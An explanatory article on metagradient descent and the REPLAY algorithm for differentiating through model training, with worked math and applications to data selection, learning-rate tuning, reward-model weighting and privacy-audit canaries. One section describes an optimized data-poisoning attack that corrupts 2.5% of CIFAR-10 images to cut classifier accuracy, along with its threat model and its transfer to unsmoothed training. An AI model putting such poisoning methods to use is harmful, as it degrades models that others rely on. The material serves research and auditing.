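# Metagradient descent and REPLAY: differentiating through model training to select or poison data

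## What is a metagradient, and how does REPLAY compute it?

Before training a machine-learning model, a developer has to decide which examples it will learn from, how much each should count, and how far the model should move at each update. These decisions shape the finished model, but their effect usually becomes clear only after training. Even for the choice of examples alone, nobody can train a model on every possible set and keep the best. Each example can be included or left out, so a pool of n examples contains 2^n possible training sets. With 300 examples that is about 10^90 sets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and real pools contain millions or billions of examples.

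Training itself avoids this kind of search by using gradients. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss measures how badly the network does on an example. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter were increased slightly. A training step computes this gradient on a small batch of examples, moves all the parameters a little in the opposite direction, and passes the result to the next step. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, and many optimizers pass on more than the parameters. Adam, a very common one, also passes on a running average of past gradients and another of their squares. The optimizer state is everything that one step passes to the next.

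A metagradient is the gradient of a number measured on the trained model, such as its loss on held-out examples, with respect to metaparameters. A metaparameter is any continuous quantity that the developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each step), the pixels of a training image, or a data weight, which multiplies one example's loss. Data weights turn the choice of a training set into a continuous problem. A weight of 1 means ordinary training on the example, a weight of 0 removes it, and values in between are allowed. The training function takes the metaparameters as input and outputs the number measured on the trained model, so evaluating it once means training a model from start to finish.

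The metagradient is the gradient of the training function with respect to the metaparameters. When the metaparameters are data weights, it has one entry per training example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes each entry as the response of the measured value to an infinitesimal change in that example's weight. Older papers call the metagradient a hypergradient or outer gradient.

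In March 2025, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas, Benjamin Chen, Axel Feldmann, William Moses and Aleksander Madry, a group centered at MIT, published REPLAY, an algorithm for computing metagradients. They paired it with metagradient descent (MGD), which trains a model, computes the metagradient, uses it to adjust the metaparameters, and trains again. *Metagradient Descent* (Chen, 2025), an MIT thesis on the same work, divides the contribution into two parts, REPLAY and a way to make training smooth enough for the metagradients to be useful.

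### Working backwards through training

The crude way to estimate a metagradient is to change one metaparameter slightly, retrain, measure how the result changes, and repeat for each of the others. With one metaparameter for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset, this takes 50,001 training runs, including a baseline run with nothing changed. The chain rule gives all 50,000 derivatives together.

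Write z for the metaparameters, s_t for the optimizer state after t steps, and T for the total number of steps. Each update has the form

s_(t+1) = h_t(s_t, z)

where h_t covers everything that happens in that step, including the gradient computation on its batch. After the last step a measurement φ turns the final state into a single number, so the training function is f(z) = φ(s_T).

The metaparameters can enter at every step. Raising an example's weight alters each update in which the example takes part, and each altered update alters every state after it. The metagradient adds up these effects, with one term per step:

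∂f/∂z = Σ Δ_(t+1) · ∂h_t(s_t, z)/∂z, for t from 0 to T − 1

The second factor is the direct response of a single update to z, with the incoming state held still. The first factor, Δ_(t+1), is the sensitivity of the final measurement to the state that the update produced. At the end of training this sensitivity is easy to find, because Δ_T is just the derivative of φ. Each earlier one follows from the one after it:

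Δ_t = Δ_(t+1) · ∂h_t(s_t, z)/∂s_t

Step-wise differentiation starts at the last step and moves towards the first, adding one term to the sum at each step. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) presents this as a short loop for data weights. Each pass loads the state and the batch, multiplies the update by the current sensitivity to get a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to the weights and the state. Using a single number avoids writing out the full matrix ∂h_t/∂s_t, which has as many entries as the square of the size of the state.

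One backward sweep computes the derivatives of only one measured quantity, but with respect to every metaparameter, however many there are. Computing separate metagradients for the losses on 100 test examples therefore takes 100 sweeps, as Chen and colleagues point out, while computing the metagradient of the average loss takes one.

### A calculation with two examples

A model with a single parameter θ is enough to show the whole procedure. The parameter starts at 0. The first training example has a loss of half the squared distance from θ to 1, and the second has half the squared distance to 3. Both data weights, z₁ and z₂, equal 1. The learning rate is 0.1, both examples take part in both steps, and the final measurement is half the squared distance from θ to 2. The optimizer keeps no running averages, so θ is the entire state. Each update is

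θ_(t+1) = θ_t − 0.1 × [z₁(θ_t − 1) + z₂(θ_t − 3)]

The first step moves the parameter from 0 to 0 + 0.1 × (1 + 3) = 0.4. The second moves it to 0.4 + 0.1 × (0.6 + 2.6) = 0.72. The measurement is then ½ × (0.72 − 2)² = 0.8192.

The backward sweep starts with the sensitivity at the end, which is 0.72 − 2 = −1.28. The derivative of an update is −0.1(θ_t − 1) with respect to z₁, −0.1(θ_t − 3) with respect to z₂, and 1 − 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.8 with respect to the incoming parameter. The sensitivity one step earlier is therefore −1.28 × 0.8 = −1.024.

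| Step | Parameter before the step | Sensitivity after the step | Term for z₁ | Term for z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.4 | −1.28 | −1.28 × 0.06 = −0.0768 | −1.28 × 0.26 = −0.3328 |
| First | 0 | −1.024 | −1.024 × 0.1 = −0.1024 | −1.024 × 0.3 = −0.3072 |
| Sum | | | −0.1792 | −0.6400 |

The metagradient is (−0.1792, −0.64). Both entries are negative, so more weight on either example would lower the final measurement. This is because two short steps leave the parameter well below 2, and both examples pull it upwards, the second much harder. When we retrain with z₂ at 1.01, the parameter ends at about 0.7250 and the measurement falls by 0.00638, close to the predicted 0.0064.

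The metagradient is less accurate for larger changes. If we remove the second example entirely, it predicts a rise of 0.64, but retraining gives a rise of about 0.82. The derivative is exact at the point where it is computed, but only a linear approximation away from that point.

A step of metagradient descent moves the weights against the metagradient. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become 1.0896 and 1.32, and retraining from scratch with them lowers the measurement from 0.8192 to about 0.618.

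The metagradient is also specific to this two-step run. If training had continued until the parameter settled, it would have settled at exactly 2, and both derivatives would be zero. Methods based on implicit differentiation assume that training has reached an optimum, so they would describe the settled case instead of the two-step run.

### Where the memory goes

In the example, the backward sweep needed the parameter's value before each step, first 0.4 and then 0. Two numbers are easy to store, but for a real network, the need for the parameter values before every step is the main obstacle.

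Automatic differentiation software, the standard tool for computing gradients, records the intermediate results of a calculation and then works through them in reverse. To differentiate through a whole training run, it would have to record the intermediate results of every step. If a small image classifier produces a million intermediate numbers per image, at four bytes each, a batch of 1,000 images takes up 4 gigabytes. Twenty passes over CIFAR-10, a small task by current standards, would take 1,000 steps at that batch size. The full record would take up 4 terabytes, not counting the intermediate results of the gradient computations inside each step.

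Step-wise differentiation avoids most of that memory use because it differentiates one update at a time and can discard that update's intermediate results before moving to the next. It still needs the state s_t at every step, in reverse order, but training produces the states in forward order and overwrites them. Saving every state would solve this, but the storage required grows in proportion to both the size of the model and the number of training steps. For a language model with 125 million parameters, the size of the GPT-2 model that Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tune, the Adam state takes up about 1.5 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so saving every state from a run of 1,024 steps would take about 1.5 terabytes of disk space.

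### The REPLAY algorithm

REPLAY trades storage for repeated computation. It saves a few states and recovers the others by running parts of training again.

This works only if the second run reproduces the first, so training has to be deterministic. The developer fixes the initial parameters, the order of the data and any random changes to the examples. The low-level arithmetic also has to repeat exactly, since graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from run to run and get slightly different sums. If the two runs diverged, the backward sweep would combine states from different trajectories, and the result would not be the derivative of any actual run.

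When training is deterministic, REPLAY divides it into k segments of equal length and saves only the state at the start of each. The backward sweep begins with the last segment. REPLAY loads that segment's starting state and runs the segment again, this time dividing it into k parts and saving the state at the start of each. It repeats this process on smaller and smaller parts until they are single steps, which gives it the states the sweep needs. REPLAY deletes each state after the sweep has used it, and moves to the previous segment when the current one is finished.

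With 1,024 states and k = 32, two levels are enough. The first pass saves the states at steps 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 992. REPLAY then runs from step 992 to the end, saving every state, and goes back through those 32 states before deleting them. It does the same for the segment starting at step 960, then the one starting at 928, and so on back to step 0. It holds at most 32 segment starts and 32 states from the current segment, about 64 in all. For the 125-million-parameter model, that is 96 gigabytes instead of 1.5 terabytes.

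In general, the algorithm stores about k log_k T states, because there are log_k T levels with at most k states at each. Every level runs through training about once, so the algorithm needs about log_k T extra passes, which is two in this case, or one if the original training run already saved the segment starts. The choice of k trades storage against computation. With k = 4, the same run needs about 20 stored states and five extra passes. Both requirements grow slowly with the length of training. A run of about a million steps with k = 32 needs 128 stored states and four extra passes, twice as many of each as a run a thousandth as long.

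Apart from rounding, REPLAY computes the exact derivative, the same one that saving every state would give. Ilyas and Engstrom state that for data weights it takes T + T log T training steps and memory that grows as log T.

Other groups have since built on the method. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library with REPLAY's checkpointing scheme and an alternative. The alternative's computation grows only in proportion to the number of training steps, while its storage grows with the square root of that number. *GUILD* (2026) applies REPLAY to robot learning. It gives each whole demonstration a weight, and the metagradient gives each demonstration's effect on performance in a target setting.

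### Earlier ways of differentiating through training

Differentiating through a training run is a much older idea than REPLAY. Most earlier methods work around the storage problem.

Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, tried to avoid saved states by running training in reverse. They used gradient descent with momentum, an optimizer that keeps a velocity and multiplies it by a decay factor such as 0.9 at every step. Dividing by 0.9 would undo this exactly, except that a computer loses the last digits of the velocity in each multiplication. In reverse, the errors grow exponentially until the run ends far from where it began. They therefore stored just the lost digits, which at a decay of 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits per parameter per step instead of 32, a 200-fold saving. This let them tune 800 learning rates for a 100-step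 run, as well as the individual pixels of ten training images. But the method depends on the algebra of one optimizer, and the amount stored still grows with every step.

Forward-mode differentiation needs no saved states. In *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (2017), Franceschi, Donini and colleagues updated the derivative of the current state with respect to every metaparameter at each training step. In the two-example problem, these derivatives are (0.1, 0.3) after the first step and (0.14, 0.5) after the second. Multiplying the second pair by the final sensitivity of −1.28 gives (−0.1792, −0.64) again. However, the method stores one number for each pairing of a parameter with a metaparameter. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons* (2020) reduces the number of metaparameters by sharing one learning rate across many steps. This is reasonable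 for learning rates, but data weights can't be shared this way. With 50,000 data weights and a model of 10 million parameters, the derivatives would take up 2 terabytes. When Franceschi and colleagues gave each of 5,000 handwritten digits its own weight to find the half that were mislabeled, they used the reverse method.

Stopping the backward sweep early, so that it covers only the last K steps, takes less computation but gives an approximate metagradient. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018) proved in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* that the error shrinks exponentially as K grows, provided that the training loss is bowl-shaped around the final stretch of training. In their experiments, short sweeps often did about as well as full ones in half the computing time. However, if the model sees each example only once, the derivative for the weight of any example used before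 the last K steps is exactly zero, however much that example affected the model. Even in the two-example problem, where both examples appear in both steps, a one-step sweep gives (−0.0768, −0.3328), roughly half the correct values.

REPLAY belongs to a fourth family, checkpointing, which saves some states and recomputes the rest. Maclaurin and colleagues judged that checkpointing would take too much memory for large networks trained over thousands of batches. They had in mind saving a fixed fraction of all states, so the number saved would grow in proportion to the length of training. Shaban and colleagues list a better variant that saves a state every √T steps. REPLAY does the same when k = √T, as in the case of 1,024 states and k = 32. The storage needed by Bergson's alternative scheme also grows with √T. Recursion lets REPLAY save even fewer states, down to a number that grows only with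 the logarithm of T.

In the table, p is the size of the optimizer state and m the number of metaparameters.

| Method | Computation grows with | Storage grows with | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward mode | m × T | p × m | Yes |
| Reverse mode, every state saved | T | p × T | Yes |
| Reverse mode, last K steps only | K | p × K | No |
| Checkpoint every √T steps | T | p × √T | Yes |
| REPLAY | T × log_k T | p × k × log_k T | Yes |

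### Practical limits

Counting passes through training underestimates the compute a metagradient needs, because a backward step takes more compute than a training step. An ordinary update uses a gradient computed by a backward pass through the network, so differentiating the update requires a backward pass over that backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues name this as the main reason that REPLAY takes noticeably more compute than training a model once. Their implementation also needs 32-bit arithmetic, while large models usually train faster at lower precision. Ordinary training is also sped up by kernels, which are hand-tuned routines for operations such as attention, and these had no counterpart for the double backward pass. Ilyas and Engstrom put the total compute for one metagradient at three to five times that of training the model.

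Despite these limits, Quirke and colleagues differentiated through the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 130 million tokens, in 32-bit arithmetic. They froze the original parameters and trained only small adapter matrices, which keeps the optimizer state far smaller than the model.

A metagradient can be unusable even with a correct algorithm and enough disk space. When *MathaMAGICal* (2026) differentiated through the full training run of a model with only 86 million parameters, the numbers overflowed. Ordinary training routines also often yield metagradients that are exact but useless for predicting the effect of any change larger than an infinitesimal one.

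## Why must training be made smoother first, and how much harm can optimised poison do?

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) introduced REPLAY in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. They found that the metagradients of standard training routines were often infinite and generally unhelpful for choosing better metaparameters.

Infinite values can come from the backward sweep, which multiplies the sensitivity by a new factor at every step. In the two-example calculation the factor was 0.8, so the sensitivity shrank. Where the loss curves downwards, like a hilltop, the factor is greater than 1. A factor of 1.1 at each of 1,000 steps multiplies the sensitivity by more than 10^41, which exceeds the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold, about 3 × 10^38. Adam can also produce infinite values, because it divides each update by the square root of its running average of squared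 gradients, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. Engstrom and colleagues add a small positive constant inside the root to prevent this.

A finite metagradient can also be misleading. The function f(z) = z + 0.01 × sin(1000z) is a straight line with a tiny, rapid ripple. Its derivative at z = 0 is 11, which suggests that moving to z = 0.1 will raise f by 1.1. The actual rise is about 0.095. At z = 0.00314 the derivative is −9, which wrongly suggests that a move of the same length will lower f. Both derivatives are exact, but they mostly reflect the ripple, so they poorly predict the effect of a move this large.

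Training functions can ripple like this because training amplifies small differences. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that, with all randomness held fixed, changing a single weight early in training made two otherwise identical networks diverge. Altering one training image changes the weights at the first step that uses the image, so it can cause the same divergence. Networks that started from pretrained weights were orders of magnitude more stable, although this varied a lot between tasks.

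### Measuring smoothness

In optimization theory, a function f is β-smooth at a point z if, for every other point z′,

‖∇f(z) − ∇f(z′)‖ ≤ β × ‖z − z′‖

This means the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. When β is small, the gradient stays informative over longer distances. A gradient descent step with step size 1/β is guaranteed to lower f by at least ‖∇f(z)‖²/(2β). For the rippled line, β is 10,000, so the guarantee covers only a step size of 0.0001.

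Nobody can check this inequality at every z′ when each evaluation takes a full training run. There is also a risk of confusing a rough training function with a numerical error in the metagradient. Engstrom and colleagues therefore devised a score, empirical metasmoothness, that needs three training runs and no metagradients. They pick a random direction in the space of metaparameters and train once at the starting point, once a small distance along that direction, and once at twice the distance. If a_i, b_i and c_i are the values of parameter i in the three trained models, the score is

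Ŝ = Σ w_i × sign(b_i − a_i) × sign(c_i − b_i), where w_i = |c_i − a_i| / Σ_j |c_j − a_j|

The product of the two signs is 1 if the parameter keeps moving the same way and −1 if it turns back. The weight w_i is the parameter's share of the total net change, so parameters that end up almost where they started count for little. The score lies between −1 and 1. For a model with three parameters, the calculation might look like this:

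| Parameter | First change | Second change | Net change | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| 3 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Score | | | | | 0.8 |

If training were so erratic that the three runs produced unrelated models, the score would be close to 0. The signs would agree for only a third of the parameters, but the net changes of those parameters would be twice as large on average as those of the rest, so agreements and disagreements would cancel out.

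The score measures smoothness in one direction from one setting of the metaparameters. A training function can be smooth in that direction but rough in others, and its smoothness can change as metagradient descent changes the metaparameters. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that the score is an approximation, and justify it by showing that it tracks how useful metagradients are in practice.

### Which changes help

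In the main test, the researchers trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 in many configurations and computed the score for each. The metaparameters were changes to the pixels of 1,000 random training images, about 3 million numbers in all.

Standard configurations were not metasmooth. Widening the layers and scaling down the network's final outputs both made training smoother. Training was also smoother when batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network using the average and spread of each batch, came before the network's nonlinear functions instead of after them. The later experiments also used average pooling instead of max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image. A tiny change in the pixels can switch which value is the largest, while an average changes gradually.

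These changes reduce accuracy only slightly. The most accurate configurations were not always metasmooth, but the smoothest came close to the best accuracy. In the setup later used for poisoning, the smoothed network scored 92.4% and its ordinary counterpart 92.8%.

They then altered the pixels using metagradients to raise the trained model's validation loss. The loss rose more in smoother configurations. This is good evidence that the score measures something useful, though it comes from one small architecture and one dataset. They used the same score to choose the learning rate and Adam's extra constant when fine-tuning a language model with 2 billion parameters.

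Researchers cannot yet predict from theory which changes will make a given training routine smooth, so they try a fixed list of modifications and keep the combination with the best score. Ilyas and Engstrom, who need the same property for training-data attribution, also restrict themselves to smoothed routines. Metagradient results therefore usually describe a modified version of training, and researchers must test separately whether they hold for the ordinary version.

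### Poisoning a training set

An attacker could optimize the same pixels to harm the model. In accuracy-degrading data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a small share of the training data so that the model performs badly in general. This is harder than planting a backdoor, which affects only inputs that contain a trigger, or causing an error on one chosen example. Most of the training data is still clean, so it continues to train the model towards correct answers.

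Engstrom and colleagues assume that the attacker has the whole training set, knows how the victim will train, and may change up to a fixed share of the examples. The attacker aims to maximise the trained model's average loss on new examples from the same source, but never sees the test set, so uses a separate validation set instead. The attacker then runs metagradient descent in reverse to raise the loss.

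The attack altered 1,000 of the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%, and kept every pixel within the valid range. Test accuracy fell from about 92% to 78%, which is lower than the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on the clean data. Each step of the optimization retrained the model from new random weights with the data in a new order, so the damage does not depend on one particular run.

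The strongest earlier attack was Gradient Canceling, by Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. It starts from a set of parameters that performs badly and searches for poisoned examples whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at that point. If training reaches those parameters, the gradients no longer move it away, but it isn't guaranteed to reach them. Metagradient descent doesn't need target parameters because it differentiates through the actual training run. In Engstrom and colleagues' comparison, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

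That makes the new attack more than ten times as damaging, but the ratio depends heavily on the setup. Lu and colleagues had reported a drop of 13.7 points on CIFAR-10, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their own requirement that poisoned images be valid. This may be only part of the explanation, because when Lu and colleagues limited the poison to the normal pixel range on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the damage fell by roughly 40 to 50%, less than the fall of more than 90% needed to explain the CIFAR-10 difference. The two studies also trained different networks, and Lu and colleagues added poisoned examples to the clean data instead of replacing some of it.

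Smoothing helps the attacker find the poison, but the poison still works without it. This matters because a real attacker does not control the victim's training, and the victim has no reason to make it metasmooth. When Engstrom and colleagues inserted the finished poison into the training set of the ordinary, unsmoothed network, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, about 70% of the drop in the smoothed network.

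This test removes only one of the attacker's advantages. The attacker still had all the other training images, extra data from the same source, and a close copy of the victim's training procedure. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows this procedure. The transfer result does not show how much damage would remain if the victim used a very different architecture or the attacker could see only part of the data.

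Engstrom and colleagues did not report tests against defenses, and there seems to be no independent replication of the attack. The closest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who tested Sever, a defense that removes training examples with unusual gradients, against the Gradient Canceling attack on MNIST. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, Sever recovered 2.9 to 10 points of accuracy when pixel values were unrestricted, but only 0.9 to 1.6 points when they stayed within the valid range. The metagradient poison also stays within the valid range, so this kind of filter may not help much against it.

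### Canaries for privacy audits

Optimized training images can also help protect people's data. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2026) used them to check how much a model reveals about its training examples. Ilyas co-authored this paper too.

The audits concern differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one example can affect the outcome of training. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing an example can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The usual way to achieve differential privacy is DP-SGD, which caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update.

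The theory behind DP-SGD gives an upper bound on ε, which may be far above the real leakage. An audit gives a lower bound. The auditor prepares a set of examples, called canaries, and adds a random half of them to the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which ones went in, usually by checking which have a low loss. Ignoring δ, the privacy guarantee limits the chance of a correct guess to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% when ε is 1. If an auditor gets 75 of 100 guesses right, the lower bound on ε is about 0.7, after allowing for luck at the 95% confidence level. A lower bound above the theoretical upper bound would probably mean there is a bug in the training code.

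A good canary has a low loss if the model trained on it and a high loss otherwise. Ordinary photographs make poor canaries because a model can do well on them without having trained on them. Boglioni and colleagues start with 1,000 ordinary images. In each round they train a model on a random half, compute the metagradient of the gap between the two halves' losses, and adjust the pixels to widen the gap. After 500 rounds the canaries look like random shapes and patterns.

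The table gives the average lower bounds from five audits of models trained from scratch using DP-SGD with ε = 8. In these audits, the auditor sees pairs of canaries and guesses which one in each pair was used in training. A reviewer of the paper suggested Gradient Max, a simpler method that alters images to make their gradients as large as possible in an already trained model.

| Dataset | Metagradient canaries | Random images | Mislabeled images | Gradient Max |
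|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| MNIST | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.45 |

The metagradient canaries beat both standard choices on all four datasets, but they lost to Gradient Max on CIFAR-10, although that method doesn't differentiate through training. Every bound is also far below 8, which could mean that DP-SGD leaks much less than its guarantee allows, or that the canaries are still too weak to expose the leakage. With ε set to 1, the noise obscured most of the signal. The bound on CIFAR-10 was zero, and the metagradient canaries did worse than random images on MNIST in a second audit procedure.

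As with the poison, the canaries worked on models other than the one used to design them. Boglioni and colleagues optimized them on a small ResNet-9 without privacy protection, while the CIFAR models in the table are larger Wide ResNets trained with DP-SGD. The canaries also worked on a vision transformer, a quite different architecture, where they gave a bound of 0.71 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.09 for random images and 0.50 for Gradient Max. When the transformer was first trained on public images without privacy protection, the bound rose to 1.74, compared with 0.21 for Gradient Max. Optimizing one set of canaries takes 96 to 120 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, but because the canaries transfer, an auditor can reuse the set for many models trained on the same dataset.

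Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) independently tested the published CIFAR-10 canaries in *Detectability without Interference*. At ε = 10, these canaries gave a lower bound of 0.86, compared with 0.21 for random images and 0.45 for mislabeled ones. At ε = 1, every type of canary gave a bound close to zero. These results agree well with the original paper.

The metagradient canaries did less well on models trained without privacy protection. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the audit detected 15% of the metagradient canaries used in training, compared with 22% of simple mislabeled images. Dagréou and colleagues point to interference between canaries as a weakness of such audits. If two canaries are similar, training on one also lowers the loss on the other, which makes it harder to tell which of them was in the data. An auditor can avoid this by testing one canary at a time over many training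 runs. *OptiFluence*, a 2026 method by Yaghini and colleagues, designs canaries for these multi-run audits and achieves near-perfect detection on four image datasets. However, an audit of this type took 168 hours of computing time in Dagréou and colleagues' comparison.

Their own method, IBIS, keeps the single training run and chooses canaries that the network represents in unrelated ways. It detected 31% of its canaries in the test without privacy protection. Part of that lead came from tailoring the canaries to the random crops and flips used in training; without tailoring, it detected 21%. IBIS keeps updating one model as the canaries change and approximates the gradient with implicit differentiation, rather than differentiating through a full training run. This takes 1.2 hours instead of about 100. Under DP-SGD, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the metagradient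 canaries, so an exact metagradient seems unnecessary for this task.

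## How well does the method choose training data and learning rates?

Data weights make the choice of training examples continuous. But a developer who needs an ordinary dataset must turn the weights back into a list of examples, and it isn't obvious what to do with an example whose weight is 0.4.

Engstrom and colleagues keep a list throughout and use weights only to work out how to change it. They describe the list by counts. An example with a count of 0 is absent, and one with a count of 2 appears twice. They train on the current list as usual until a late step k. At that step alone, they add the loss of every candidate example to the batch's loss, each multiplied by a weight z_i that equals zero:

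loss at step k = Σ ℓ(x) over the batch + Σ z_i × ℓ(x_i) over all candidates

The zeros leave training unchanged, but the derivatives with respect to them are generally not zero. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the entry for candidate i is

g_i = −η × Δ_(k+1) · ∇ℓ(x_i)

where Δ_(k+1) is the sensitivity of the final measurement to the parameters just after step k. One backward sweep finds this sensitivity, and each candidate then needs only its own gradient at step k. Even candidates that are not on the list get an entry.

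A negative entry means that giving the example slightly more weight would lower the loss on the target set, so the example's count goes up by 1. A positive entry lowers the count by 1, unless the count is already 0. For example, if three examples have counts of 1, 0 and 2 and entries of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.02, their counts become 0, 1 and 3 if all three are updated. Changing every count at once would alter the dataset drastically, so each round updates only a fraction of them. The next round trains a new model on the updated dataset.

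The added weights can't affect anything before step k, so the backward sweep stops there. In the first experiment below, k was 2,800 out of 3,125 steps, so the sweep covered only the last 325. In the instruction-tuning experiment, it covered the last 150. A shortened sweep normally gives a derivative of zero to any example seen only in earlier steps. That doesn't happen here, because every candidate enters at step k. However, the derivative measures an example's effect on a nearly finished model, so it could have the wrong sign for an example that helps mainly at the start of training.

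### Choosing image–caption pairs

The first test was DataComp, a competition in which the organizers fix the model and training procedure and entrants choose only the data. The model is CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. The small version offers 12.8 million image–caption pairs from the web, and the score is an average over 38 evaluation tasks.

Engstrom and colleagues adjusted the method for CLIP, which learns by telling each image's caption apart from the others in the batch. Because an example's loss depends on the rest of the batch, they rewrote the loss so that giving a candidate a weight of 1 is equivalent to adding it to the batch. They also split the pool into eight parts and updated one part per round. Counts can't fall below zero, so the updates tended to make the dataset grow. After some rounds, they therefore fixed its size, adding the examples with the most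 negative metagradient entries and removing those with the most positive.

The data chosen by metagradient descent beat the previous leader, EcoDatum, by about as much as EcoDatum had beaten no filtering. The method overtook EcoDatum after only a few rounds.

This is a large gain, but the selection used a lot of information about the tasks. For 27 of the 38 tasks, the researchers built target sets from spare data from the same task, such as ImageNet's training images, and kept the test examples separate so that the method did not optimize for the test answers. The target sets still had the same kinds of images and labels as the tests, which a developer building a general-purpose model may not know in advance. The overall score is an average, so it doesn't show how much the other 11 tasks gained.

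Engstrom and colleagues also had fewer examples to choose from than earlier entrants, which probably worked against the method. DataComp distributes web links instead of images, and about 20% of the pool was no longer available. The missing examples may not have been typical of the pool, however.

### Choosing instruction-tuning examples

Instruction tuning trains a language model on examples of requests and good responses. Engstrom and colleagues chose training data from 270,679 such examples to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, using small adapter matrices (LoRA). They aimed to improve accuracy on BBH, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They compared their results with those of LESS, a 2024 method that picks examples whose gradients resemble those of the target examples.

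| Training data | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Chosen by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Chosen by MGD | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The 1.5-percentage-point gain on BBH is uncertain because the test has only 920 questions. The gain amounts to about 14 more correct answers, and the standard error of a single accuracy score on a test of this size is about 1.6 points. The MMLU gain over training on all the data is less likely to be due to chance, since it amounts to about 240 more correct answers on 18,721 questions.

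Overfitting limits how much this optimization can help. The method adjusted 270,679 counts to lower the loss on just 23 target examples for BBH and 57 for MMLU. Over successive rounds, the loss on these examples diverged from the loss on held-out ones. The researchers used a random part of the target set in each round and chose the stopping point with validation data, but they had only 46 validation examples for BBH and 228 for MMLU.

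### Tuning a learning-rate schedule

Learning rates are continuous, so optimizing them requires no surrogate. It does require differentiating through the training run, because learning rates change the path of training without appearing in the loss. Methods based on implicit differentiation can't tune them because they use only the loss around the final model.

Engstrom and colleagues defined a learning rate schedule for a CIFAR-10 classifier by its values at evenly spaced points, with straight lines between them. They started from a flat schedule, which is a poor choice, and ran 50 steps of MGD. The result matched the best schedule from a grid search over the starting, peak and final learning rates and the time of the peak. The grid had more than 1,000 schedules according to the main text and 528 according to an appendix, but the values listed in the appendix give 1,188 combinations.

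Each metagradient takes about as much compute as three to five training runs, so 50 steps use the equivalent of 150 to 250 runs, well below what the grid search uses. But a grid search can run on many machines at once, whereas MGD's steps must run one after another. The comparison is also fairly coarse, since the final test used only 1,000 images. The researchers advise against using MGD for a handful of well-studied settings like these. They suggest trying it on settings too numerous for a grid, such as a separate learning rate for every layer of a language model.

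### Learning weights for reward models

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) trains directly with continuous data weights instead of counts. It applies them to reward models, which score a chatbot's responses and often guide its later training. A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with each pair labeled to show which response people preferred. Its loss on a pair is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the preferred response and the other response, and σ turns the difference into a probability.

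The training data were 155,577 votes by users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The researchers wanted a model that could judge science, mathematics and coding answers well, so their target set contained 6,796 pairs of answers labeled by qualified people or by checking against correct answers.

The researchers usually divide a training run into 10 or 20 segments and update the data weights after each one, rather than only at the end of the run. In each segment, they train the model, measure the target loss, and differentiate back to the start of the segment to compute the update. Training then continues from where it stopped. After the last segment, they reset the model to its initial parameters and begin a new pass with the improved weights.

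Weights learned for individual examples can't be applied to new data, so the researchers also learned a rule for computing weights. An existing OpenAI model converts the prompt and each of the two responses into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. The rule multiplies each of these 4,608 numbers by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and a learned constant, and applies a function that keeps the weight positive. It has 4,609 parameters regardless of the dataset's size. In a test with about 45,000 pairs, the rule did about as well as individual weights.

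The rule also transferred to other models and data. Driss and colleagues learned it with a reward model of 0.5 billion parameters, then used it unchanged to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The rule improved on unweighted training at every size, including when they applied it to a dataset about three times as large, consisting mostly of examples not used to fit it. Reusing the rule saved compute because the larger models needed no metagradients.

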